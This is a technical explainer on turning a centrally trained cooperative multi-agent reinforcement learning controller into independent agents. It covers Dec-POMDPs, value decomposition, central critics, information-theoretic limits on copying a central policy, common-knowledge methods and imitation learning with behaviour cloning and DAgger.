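# Turning a centrally trained multi-agent controller into independent agents: imitation, reconstruction and communication used only in training

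## What does it mean to decentralise a centrally learned controller?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several agents can learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. The agents may be robots, vehicles or units in a video game. Learning takes a very large number of trials, so developers usually run it in a simulator, which contains far more information than any agent will have outside it.

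Suppose eight robots fetch shelves in a warehouse. In the simulator, one program can read the position of every robot and shelf and choose all eight moves together. On the warehouse floor, with no radio link, each robot has only its own sensors and a memory of what it has sensed and done. Decentralising the controller means replacing that one program with eight separate ones, each running on its own robot, while losing as little of the team's performance as possible.

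Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, consider a permanent connection to a central node realistic in some warehouses but restrictive for a fleet of drones. Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans*, describe a harder case, in which robots searching a disaster area for survivors must spread out and travel deep under rubble, both of which can cut off their wireless signal.

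### One reward, many partial views

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple, which in slightly simplified notation is $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma\rangle$:

- $I$ is the set of $n$ agents, here the eight robots.
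- $S$ is the set of states. A state $s$ is everything true of the warehouse at one moment.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
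- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations after a step.
- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

No agent observes $s$ directly. Agent $i$ has only its local history $h_i$, which lists in order every action it has taken so far in the episode and the observation that followed each one. The whole history matters because a robot that passed a blocked aisle ten steps ago should still avoid it. Amato points out that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. In practice, a recurrent neural network replaces the full list with an internal summary that it carries from one step to the next.

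A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A central controller has a joint policy $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h})$, where $\mathbf{h} = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ pools all the histories, and it may attach any probabilities it likes to the joint actions. Separate agents can carry out only a product policy, with one factor per agent:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

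The formula imposes two restrictions. Each factor depends on one agent's history alone, and each agent makes its random choices independently of the others.

Decentralising a deterministic controller is difficult because the robots cannot observe the full state. If they could, each robot would simply run a copy of the central program, work out all eight moves and carry out its own.

### Central, independent, and in between

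Developers can arrange training and use in three ways. The first is central training and execution, where one controller learns and then directs the whole team, which requires fast and reliable communication for as long as the team operates. The second is independent learning, where each agent learns from its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Nothing needs decentralising afterwards, but each agent's environment keeps changing because its teammates are also learning, a problem called non-stationarity. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) note that independent Q-learning, the classic method of this kind, has no guarantee of converging but is often a surprisingly strong baseline.

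Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) falls between them. Training may use anything the simulator can provide, but each finished policy must choose actions using only its agent's local history.

Good coordination is easier to reach with a central controller. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates this with three agents who must each name a whole number so that the total is 10. If all three say 3, the total is 9. Every agent gets the same signal that this is too low, so all three may move to 4, which makes 12. Separate learners can't settle which of them should change, so they have to find a working combination by chance. A controller that chooses for the agents in turn can raise the first number to 4 and leave the other two at 3.

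Decentralisation also makes finding an optimal policy harder in the worst case. According to Amato's summary, the complexity is essentially exponential when a single controller pools the observations and essentially doubly exponential for a Dec-POMDP.

The difficulty with central control is the number of joint actions, which is $k^n$ if each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II with one agent per unit. A unit can move in four directions, stop, do nothing (if dead) or attack a particular enemy. With five marines against six, each marine has 12 actions, which makes about 249,000 joint actions. With 27 marines against 30, each has 36 actions, which makes roughly $10^{42}$ joint actions, before ruling out targets that are out of range. Twenty-seven separate policies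 would need only 972 outputs in total. A central controller can avoid considering every combination by choosing for one agent at a time, as in the example of the three numbers, but then the later choices depend on the earlier ones, which agents acting without communication cannot access.

### Where CTDE came from

The idea began in planning, where the computer already has a full model of the problem. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011, first published in 2008), Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis assumed that a central planner computes the policies offline and gives them to the agents to carry out. Amato traces it further back, to the economics of teams in the 1950s.

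Kraemer and Banerjee carried it over to learning. They compared training to a rehearsal, in which actors use prompters and take breaks that they will not have on the night. In their method an outside observer, such as a computer with an overhead camera, tells each learner the hidden state and its teammates' last actions. The learner first estimates the value of joint actions as if the state were always visible. It then learns $Q(s, h_i, \mathbf{a})$, the reward to expect from joint action $\mathbf{a}$ given both the state and its own history, and averages out whatever it will not know later:

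$$Q(h_i, a_i) = \sum_{s}\sum_{a_{-i}} P(s, a_{-i} \mid h_i)\, Q(s, h_i, \mathbf{a}).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions, and $P(s, a_{-i} \mid h_i)$ is the learner's guess at the hidden facts from its own history. The deployed agent uses only the left-hand side. In the later journal version, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning*, Kraemer and Banerjee (2016) proved that the method converges in probability under certain conditions and found that the extra information can speed up learning.

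CTDE has since become the dominant approach to cooperative problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a design principle rather than an algorithm, and most uses of it follow one of two designs.

### Value decomposition and central critics

Value decomposition starts from an action value, $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, which estimates the total future reward after joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The aim is to build it out of local scores $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ in such a way that each agent's best local action belongs to the best joint action:

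$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\big).$$

When this holds, each agent can pick the action with its own highest local score, and together these actions form the joint action that a central controller would have picked from $Q_{tot}$. The simplest way to guarantee this is to make $Q_{tot}$ the sum of the local scores. Rashid and colleagues showed with QMIX that a looser rule is enough, which is that $Q_{tot}$ must never fall when a local score rises ($\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$ for every agent).

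QMIX enforces the rule with a mixing network, a small neural network with non-negative weights that combines the local scores into $Q_{tot}$. The global state feeds a second set of networks that generate the mixing weights, so the state can change how the scores combine without breaking the rule. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared gap between $Q_{tot}$ and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. After training, the developer discards the mixing network and keeps the local networks.

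A game with two agents and two actions, A and B, shows what the rule allows. The team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ, and 8 if both choose B. A sum of local scores cannot fit these payoffs, because it would give the two matching outcomes the same total as the two mismatched ones, and here the totals are 8 and 2. QMIX can fit them, since B is better for each agent whatever the other does. If the payoff for both choosing A rises from 0 to 2, A becomes the better reply to A while B remains the better reply to B. Neither agent then has a fixed ranking of its own actions, so QMIX can no longer represent the payoffs. The same holds wherever an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same step.

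The other common design pairs local actors with a central critic. An actor is an agent's policy; a critic is a network that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training compares what happened with that estimate. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, studied the best-known version, MAPPO, a multi-agent form of the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its critic takes in global information. If the team does better than the critic expected, the advantage $\mathrm{Adv}$ is positive and each agent's chosen action becomes more likely; if worse, less likely. Written with local histories, each agent maximises the average of

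$$\min\big(\rho_i\,\mathrm{Adv},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\mathrm{Adv}\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{old}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

The clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio $\rho_i$ more than $\epsilon$ away from 1, which keeps each update small. The critic is used only during training.

The critic's global view often makes little difference. Yu and colleagues also ran PPO with a critic limited to local information, and the two versions scored about the same on most StarCraft battles. One exception was the battle of 27 marines against 30, where one form of the global critic reached a median win rate of 93.8%, compared with 69.5% for the local one. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, the global critic averaged 23.04 with five players and the local critic 20.75, but with two players the local critic was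 very slightly ahead. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, concluded from theory and experiment that a central critic is not strictly better.

A global critic can make learning faster or steadier (or noisier), but it cannot make an agent act on something the agent does not observe. In a basic actor-critic method, the update to agent $i$ multiplies the critic's estimate $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the direction that makes action $a_i$ more likely after history $h_i$. That direction does not depend on what the teammates saw or did, so over many samples only the average of $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ over their histories and actions affects the result. An accurate local critic would learn the same average.

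### Putting global information into the policy, and taking it out

QMIX and MAPPO both use global information to shape the learning signal, but not as an input to each agent's policy. A QMIX agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, and a MAPPO agent samples its action from $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. Neither expression includes the state $s$, so the agents lose no inputs at deployment. The drawback is that during training the team never plays as well as a fully informed team could, so it never learns from examples of such play. Li and colleagues argue that most CTDE methods underuse central training for this reason.

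The alternative is to condition the policy itself on global information, as $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, z)$, where $z$ might be the full state, a summary of it or messages from teammates. The team can then learn strategies that depend on $z$, but the agents won't have $z$ once deployed, so something has to replace it. Amato calls this much harder than it seems and reports that such methods are uncommon. Rashid and colleagues also warn that a central policy relies on more information than any single agent has.

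A centrally learned controller can be decentralised in three main ways. The first is distillation, in which each student agent learns to imitate a fully informed teacher using its own local history. The second is to reconstruct the missing information by training each agent to estimate $z$ from $h_i$ and act on the estimate. The third is to let the agents exchange messages during training and then remove the channel, either at once or gradually.

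All three need a measure of mismatch, and two are standard. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between estimates and true values, and it suits quantities such as action values or state features.

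Most of the experiments use one of four test environments:

- SMAC is the StarCraft set from Samvelyan and colleagues: each agent controls one unit with a limited sight range against a scripted enemy, and the global state is available only in training.
- SMACv2 generates a new battle each round, with random teams, random starting positions and each unit type's true sight and attack ranges, as *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (2023) describes it.
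- Google Research Football sets a few players to score against scripted opponents, though in the version Yu and colleagues used, every player already observes the full state.
- Robotic Warehouse is a grid on which robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them and put them back, while sensing only the cells around them.

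## Which central policies can separate agents carry out?

Separate agents can carry out some central policies perfectly but cannot reproduce others, however large their networks or long their training. Information theory offers a way to tell which is which by giving the smallest mismatch that independent students can reach for a given teacher. It also splits that mismatch into two parts with different remedies.

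Let $x$ be the team's joint information at one step, which may be the agents' pooled histories or the full simulator state. Agent $i$ has only its own part of $x$, written $o_i$ (its local history, if it remembers everything). The teacher is a central policy $\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid x)$, and each student is a local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$. We assume $x$ is drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the one produced by running the team with the teacher.

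### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an action measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(a) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely moves has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The conditional entropy $H(a \mid x)$ is the average uncertainty about $a$ that remains for someone who knows $x$.

Mutual information, $I(a; x) = H(a) - H(a \mid x)$, is the amount by which knowing $x$ reduces the uncertainty about $a$. It also has a conditional form:

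$$I(a_i; x \mid o_i) = H(a_i \mid o_i) - H(a_i \mid x).$$

This is how much more an observer who already has $o_i$ would learn about agent $i$'s action from seeing the rest of $x$. The last term omits $o_i$ from the usual $H(a_i \mid x, o_i)$ because $x$ already contains it. Throughout, the actions are the teacher's.

### The smallest possible mismatch

The quantity to minimise is the expected KL divergence from the teacher to the product of the students. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence breaks up into one term for the teacher and one for each student:

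$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\Big(\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid x) \,\Big\|\, \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\Big) = -H(\mathbf{a} \mid x) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\big].$$

No student can affect the first term, and each student can minimise its own term without regard to the others. Student $i$'s term equals $H(a_i \mid o_i)$ plus the expected KL divergence from $p(a_i \mid o_i)$ to $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, where

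$$p(a_i \mid o_i) = \sum_x P(x \mid o_i)\, \mu_i(a_i \mid x)$$

and $\mu_i(a_i \mid x)$ is the teacher's probability of giving action $a_i$ to agent $i$, whatever it gives the others. That divergence is smallest when the two match, so the best student plays $p(a_i \mid o_i)$, the average of what the teacher does over all the situations that look alike to agent $i$. The smallest achievable mismatch is

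$$\sum_i H(a_i \mid o_i) - H(\mathbf{a} \mid x).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_i H(a_i \mid x)$ separates it into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i H(a_i \mid x) - H(\mathbf{a} \mid x)}_{\text{correlation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i I(a_i; x \mid o_i)}_{\text{information gap}}.$$

The correlation gap is the total correlation of the teacher's actions given $x$. It is positive when the teacher randomises jointly, so that one agent's action helps predict another's even when $x$ is known. According to *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization* (2019), total correlation is largest when each variable varies a lot but can be predicted from the rest. A teacher that keeps producing new plans and always coordinates the agents fits that description and is very hard to copy.

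The information gap sums over agents how much the teacher's choice depends on facts outside $o_i$. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give the single-agent version of the condition for a zero gap: once the student's observation is fixed, nothing else in the teacher's observation may change the teacher's action.

Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, proved this identity for agents that must find paths around each other. They adapted a result they credit to *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* (2022). That paper studies translation models that output every word at once and so can mix words from two correct translations. Such a model sees the whole source sentence at every position, so it has a correlation gap but no information gap. Li and colleagues make the same distinction without the formula. They say the information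 problem also affects single agents with privileged teachers, while the correlation problem occurs only in teams.

### Two failures of one bit each

The three agents whose numbers must add up to 10 can have a correlation gap even though no agent lacks information, since they all know the target. Li and colleagues consider a teacher that picks 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, always picks 3 for the second, and then completes the sum for the third. The first and third numbers have 1 bit of entropy each, and the second has none. The joint action also has 1 bit, because the first number determines the third. The correlation gap is therefore $1 + 0 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit.

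The best student for agent 1 says 3 or 4 with equal probability, and so does the best student for agent 3, but they choose independently. The four possible outcomes are therefore equally likely. Two of them (3, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 3) add up to the required 10, while 3, 3, 3 adds up to 9 and 4, 3, 4 to 11. The copied team succeeds half the time, even though each student has copied its own part exactly, whereas a team that always plays 4, 3, 3 succeeds every time.

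Trained networks behave in the same way. Vyaltsev and colleagues trained three existing pathfinding networks on a narrow corridor where two agents must swap ends and one can step into a side cell to let the other pass. The training data held two expert solutions, one with each agent giving way. In the only state that both solutions share, exactly one agent should advance. Over five training runs, each network chose all four combinations of the agents' actions about equally often, so about half of its joint actions were collisions or stalls. The agents could exchange messages before acting, but each still chose its final action at random on its own. When they instead exchanged tentative random choices over four rounds, 94.8% of the joint actions were valid. This exchange requires a working communication channel at deployment.

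An information gap can also occur without a correlation gap. Suppose only agent 1 sees a fair coin, and agent 2 must call heads or tails to match it. Agent 1's own action has no effect, and the agents cannot exchange messages. A central teacher makes the right call every time. The coin determines the teacher's actions, so $H(\mathbf{a} \mid x) = 0$ and there is no correlation gap. But given only what agent 2 observes, the teacher's call is equally likely to be heads or tails, so $H(a_2 \mid o_2) = 1$. Since $H(a_2 \mid x) = 0$, the information gap is 1 bit. If agent 2 calls heads with probability $q$, it is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $q$ is.

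### What a different teacher can repair

Changing the teacher can fix the number game. If the teacher always plays 4, 3, 3, both gaps are zero and the copies are perfect. No teacher can fix the coin game, because any teacher that succeeds more than half the time must make agent 2's call depend on the coin, and agent 2 has no information about the coin. To be right with probability $p$, the call must carry at least $1 - h(p)$ bits about the coin, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1 - p$. A success rate of 90% needs at least 0.53 bits.

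A deterministic teacher never has a correlation gap. If $x$ settles the joint action, then $H(\mathbf{a} \mid x)$ is zero, and so is $H(a_i \mid x)$ for every agent. Choosing such a teacher need not cost any reward, either. For a given $x$, the expected return of a randomising teacher is an average over the joint actions it might pick, and at least one of those actions does as well as the average. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) proves a related theorem: for any joint policy in which the agents' choices depend on each other, there is one with independent choices and the same value in every state. (A random signal that all the agents receive would also close the correlation gap, which *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) calls the strict-product gap.)

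Separate agents may be unable to carry out even a deterministic teacher's policy, because the teacher may break ties using something they can't see. Suppose the teacher in the number game plays 3, 3, 4 or 4, 3, 3 according to a hidden bit irrelevant to the task, such as whether a counter in the simulator is odd or even. The teacher no longer randomises, so the correlation gap is zero. But agents 1 and 3 each lack the bit that decides their number, so the information gap is 2 bits. The students learn the same policies as before and still succeed half the time. A neural network trained on the full state could easily learn to break ties this way, since its reward doesn't discourage it.

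An information gap does not always mean that the agents lack something they need. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a mixed case. Two agents must cross by one of two passages, each with room for two small agents or one big one. Their sizes change from episode to episode, and neither can see the other's. A fully informed controller sends both through the shorter passage when both are small. Students that copy it can jam there, because a small agent can't tell whether its partner is also small. The sensible local policy is for each agent always to use its own passage. The agents then give up the shortcut, which requires knowing the hidden sizes, but avoid the jam, which results only from copying the wrong teacher.

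Li, Zhao and colleagues prove that copying an optimal joint policy yields optimal local policies if the mismatch is exactly zero, a condition they call identifiability. They consider this condition too strong to rely on, so they instead train the central and local policies together, like other methods that constrain the teacher.

| Teacher | Correlation gap | Information gap | Success of the copies | Best possible without messages |
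|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to 10, first number random | 1 bit | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Sum to 10, always 4, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Sum to 10, hidden tie-breaker | 0 | 2 bits | 50% | 100% |
| Match a coin that only agent 1 sees | 0 | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |

### Bits of mismatch are not lost reward

The identity measures how much the students' behavior differs from the teacher's, but not how much that difference affects performance. In the table, mismatches of 1 bit and 2 bits lead to the same success rate.

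The size of a mismatch doesn't determine how much reward is lost. If the teacher tosses a coin to decide whether two idle robots both flash green or both flash red, copying it with separate agents leaves a correlation gap of 1 bit but loses no reward. If a robot must stop for an alarm that only its teammate can hear, and the alarm sounds on one step in a thousand, the information gap is only about 0.011 bits per step, but missing the alarm might wreck the robot.

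Some results do connect the two quantities, though only in one direction. Mammadov and colleagues quote a bound for a single student. If the expected mismatch is at most $\varepsilon$ and no reward exceeds $R_{max}$ in size, then

$$V_{teacher} - V_{student} \leq \frac{2\sqrt{2}\, R_{max}}{(1 - \gamma)^2} \sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted return. The squared factor reflects the way small errors compound, as a student that slips once may land in situations where it has never seen the teacher act. With $\gamma = 0.99$, two policies can differ by at most $200 R_{max}$ in any case, and the bound only drops below that figure when $\varepsilon$ is under 0.00005. It is a reassurance for near-perfect copies and uninformative for the rest.

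*Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) bounds the value lost when a joint policy is replaced by a factored copy. The bound is the distance between the two policies' action distributions, multiplied by a constant for how steeply value changes with the actions. In a small task where agents divide up landmarks, the measured loss stayed under the bound at every checkpoint. Because this is only an upper bound, a large distance between the distributions does not imply a large loss in value.

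### What history can add

The information gap depends on what $o_i$ contains. Adding to $o_i$ never increases $H(a_i \mid o_i)$, so in principle a longer memory never makes a given teacher harder to copy.

Suppose the hidden coin keeps the same face for ten rounds, and agent 2 sees after each round whether its call was right. The information gap is 1 bit in the first round and zero from the second round on, provided agent 2 remembers its call and the outcome. Agent 2 then makes 9.5 correct calls on average, compared with 10 for the central controller and 5 for an agent that guesses afresh each round.

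If the agents act at different steps, history can also help them reproduce the teacher's random choices. For example, if agent 3 names its number one step after agent 1 and can see agent 1's number, it can complete the sum as the teacher does.

How well copying works depends on the environment. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) studies a single agent and attributes the failure of copying to cases where the state stays very uncertain even given the full history. It also shows that copying works under the deterministic filter condition, which holds, for example, when the starting state is known and the state changes without randomness. In practice, developers often give the policy only the last few observations, a technique called frame-stacking. This worked well for Atari games, but *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) notes that effective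 planning sometimes needs a much longer memory.

A history also contains only what the agent went and looked at, and a teacher that already knows the answer never demonstrates looking.

### Decentralisation as compression

Another way to find the limit is to work out how accurately local policies can reconstruct the central solution. *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems* (Dobbe, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2017) does this with rate distortion theory, the branch of information theory that relates the error in a compressed message (the distortion) to the number of bits the message may use (the rate). A local policy is like a decoder that must rebuild the central action from the few relevant bits in its own observation.

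Let $a_i^*$ be the central controller's action for agent $i$, let $\hat{a}_i$ be the action the agent takes by itself, and let $d$ be any non-negative measure of the error. Dobbe and colleagues' lower limit on the expected error is

$$D^* = \min_{p(\hat{\mathbf{a}} \mid \mathbf{a}^*)} \mathbb{E}\big[d(\hat{\mathbf{a}}, \mathbf{a}^*)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\hat{a}_i; a_j^*) \leq I(o_i; a_j^*), \quad I(\hat{a}_i; \hat{a}_j) \leq I(o_i; o_j).$$

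Both constraints follow from the rule that processing data cannot add information to it. Under the first constraint, an agent's action carries no more information about the central solution than its observation does. Under the second, two agents' actions are no more closely related than their observations are. No set of local policies can go below the minimum, and there may be none that reaches it.

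The floor has a simple form when every quantity is a single number, all of them are jointly Gaussian, and $d$ is the squared error:

$$D^* = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 (1 - \rho_i^2).$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of agent $i$'s central action, and $\rho_i$ is the correlation between that action and what the agent observes. At a correlation of 0.8, the unavoidable error is 36% of the variance; at 0.3 it is 91%. The best local policy achieves this minimum error in this case. It is a straight line that predicts the average central action given $o_i$, and it gets flatter as the correlation falls. Dobbe and colleagues describe such an agent as one that will "bet on the mean". At zero correlation, the agent takes the same action every time.

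The average of several good actions can be a bad action. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe an agent crossing ice with pits in the middle. A teacher that sees the pits goes round them on one side or the other, and a student that can't see them averages the two routes and heads for the pits.

Dobbe and colleagues also used the theory to choose which $k$ other parts of the system an agent should observe. The set with the lowest floor is the one that, combined with what the agent already has, carries the most mutual information about the central action. In a test with ten variables, the best single addition correlated strongly with the action and weakly with the agent's own observation.

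The main experiment was on an electricity grid where solar panels and car charging make the voltage vary. The agents were devices that can steady the voltage by adjusting their reactive power output. A central program solved the whole problem on past data, and each device then learned a regression from its local readings to its part of the solution. The test used a model of a real network in Arizona with 129 nodes, 53 of them controlled. Acting separately, the devices broke no voltage limits and came within 0.15% of the central optimum on average and 1.6% at worst.

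That is close to perfect decentralisation without communication, and it suggests that local readings on this grid contain most of the information each device needs. The case was favourable, though, because the program solved a fresh problem at each time step, with no planning ahead. Dobbe and colleagues warn that running such copies repeatedly could make a system unstable. They also acknowledge that the best decentralised policy may not resemble the central one, as with the two passages, in which case closeness to the central solution is the wrong goal.

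### Controllers that use only what everyone knows

Both gaps are zero if each agent can work out its own part of the central decision from $o_i$. A controller that uses only information common to all the agents guarantees this, because each agent can run an identical copy and get the same decision.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to plan centrally from common information while still using what each agent observes privately. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information and gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule assigning an action to everything the agent might privately observe. In a warehouse, for example, the common information might be the time and a list of orders loaded that morning. One robot's prescription might be to enter aisle 4 if it is clear and otherwise to wait.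 The coordinator need not be a separate machine, because each robot can compute the prescriptions from the common information and apply its own.

Nayyar and colleagues give a small example with two controllers. Both see one common bit, each also sees one private bit, and each must choose between two actions. A controller's strategy assigns an action to each of four possible observations, so each controller has $2^4 = 16$ strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common bit separately. For each value, a controller has $2^2 = 4$ possible prescriptions and the pair has 16, so the coordinator has 32 combinations to check in total. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy of the separate controllers corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so the shorter search still finds an optimal strategy.

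Over many steps, the controllers may put some of their past observations and actions into a shared memory. The coordinator then tracks a probability distribution over the state and everyone's private information, given the shared memory, and the usual mathematics for a single decision-maker applies. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier versions of the idea for particular arrangements, including one where every controller learns the full state after a delay.

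The main drawback is the number of prescriptions. An agent with 5 actions and 10 possible private observations has $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, and a long private history has far more than 10 possible values. The method also can't give an agent information it lacks. In the coin game, the agents have no common information about the coin, so the coordinator can only give agent 2 a fixed or random call, and the success rate stays at one half.

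In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) built a learned controller on a similar principle. A fact is common knowledge if every agent knows it, every agent knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Agents can have common knowledge without exchanging messages. If two agents are within each other's field of view, and each knows how far the other can see, both can work out which objects they both see. A third agent that watches them unobserved shares no common knowledge with them.

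Their method, MACKRL, arranges its policies in three levels:

1. A selector divides the team into pairs, using what all the agents commonly know.
2. A controller for each pair either picks a joint action, using what those two agents commonly know, or hands the decision down.
3. If it hands the decision down, each agent acts on its own history.

An agent can follow its own branch of this tree using only its own history. During training, the policies sample their choices, and a shared random seed ensures that all copies of a policy choose the same option. After training, they take the most probable option, so they no longer need the seed. The number of ways to pair the agents grows quickly with team size, reaching 10,395 for 11 agents. For larger teams, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues fixed a random subset of the pairings in advance, which slowed learning only modestly.

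On three StarCraft battles, MACKRL learned from fewer samples than QMIX and reached a similar final win rate. It also learned faster and performed better at the end of training than an otherwise comparable method with a central critic and fully separate policies.

A simpler experiment shows that MACKRL's benefit comes from common knowledge. Two agents played one of two matrix games, chosen by a coin toss, and each agent could see which game it was 75% of the time. The experimenters varied what share of these sightings were common knowledge rather than made separately by each agent. When none were common knowledge, MACKRL did no better than independent learners, and when all were, it matched a central controller that pooled both agents' observations. In between, it nearly always beat the independent learners but did worse than the central controller, which could still act on what only one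 agent had seen.

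## How do agents learn by imitating a central controller?

The most direct way to decentralise a controller is to use its decisions as training examples. Developers train the controller with full information, run it, and record at every step what each agent observed and which action the controller chose for it. They then train one network per agent to predict the controller's choice for that agent from the agent's own local history. For eight warehouse robots, they would train eight separate networks from the same set of recordings.

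Training on a fixed set of recordings in this way is behaviour cloning. If $a_i^*$ is the controller's action for agent $i$, the student minimises the average over the recordings of

$$L_i = -\log \pi_i(a_i^* \mid h_i),$$

which is small when the student gives the recorded action a high probability. For continuous actions, such as motor speeds, the squared distance between the two actions does the same job. Behaviour cloning needs no reward signal and no more time in the simulator. With enough data, it produces the closest copy that separate agents can make of the teacher's recorded behaviour. But the recordings contain only situations that the teacher got into, and the students soon get into others.

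### Why small errors compound

A cloned robot that turns slightly late may end up closer to a shelf than any robot did under the controller. The recordings don't include that position, so the robot's next action is more likely to be wrong too. Its teammates now also face an unfamiliar arrangement of robots.

Suppose an episode has $T$ steps worth up to 1 point each, and the students depart from the teacher with probability $\varepsilon$ per step while they are on familiar ground. In the worst case, they never recover from the first departure and earn nothing afterwards. A departure at step $t$ then costs up to $T - t + 1$ points, so the expected loss is at most

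$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

This bound grows with the square of the episode length, because a longer episode has more chances for a mistake and more reward left to lose after each one. At one mistake per thousand steps, the bound is about 5 points for a 100-step episode and about 20 for a 200-step episode. Larger teams also have more chances to make mistakes. If each of eight robots independently makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, at least one of them makes a mistake about once every 125 steps.

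### Letting the students act

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains students on the situations that they get into themselves. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it for single learners. It works as a loop:

1. Train the students on recordings of the teacher.
2. Let the students act, and record the situations they reach.
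3. Label each situation with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, retrain the students and go back to step 2.

In early rounds the teacher may choose some of the actions itself, as long as its share falls towards zero. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering a car in a racing game, with a human expert, and on playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. Labelling states in step 3 is tedious for a human, but a trained central controller can label any number of simulator states automatically, so DAgger is well suited to decentralisation.

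Lin, Debord and colleagues, in *CESMA* (2019), applied DAgger to teams and later published a fuller account as *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2021). They treat the students as a single network whose parts have no connections between them, which lets them carry over DAgger's original guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then after enough rounds (slightly more than proportional to $T$) at least one of the student teams produced along the way satisfies

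$$R_{students} \geq R_{teacher} - u\,T\mu - \text{constant}.$$

$\mu$ is the average mismatch of the best single student team, measured on the situations the students visited. $u$ is the most reward the team can lose from one wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. For example, if $\mu$ is 0.001 and $u$ is 2 because a robot can recover quickly from an error, the middle term is 0.2 points for a 100-step episode and 0.4 for a 200-step one. The term grows only in proportion to the episode's length.

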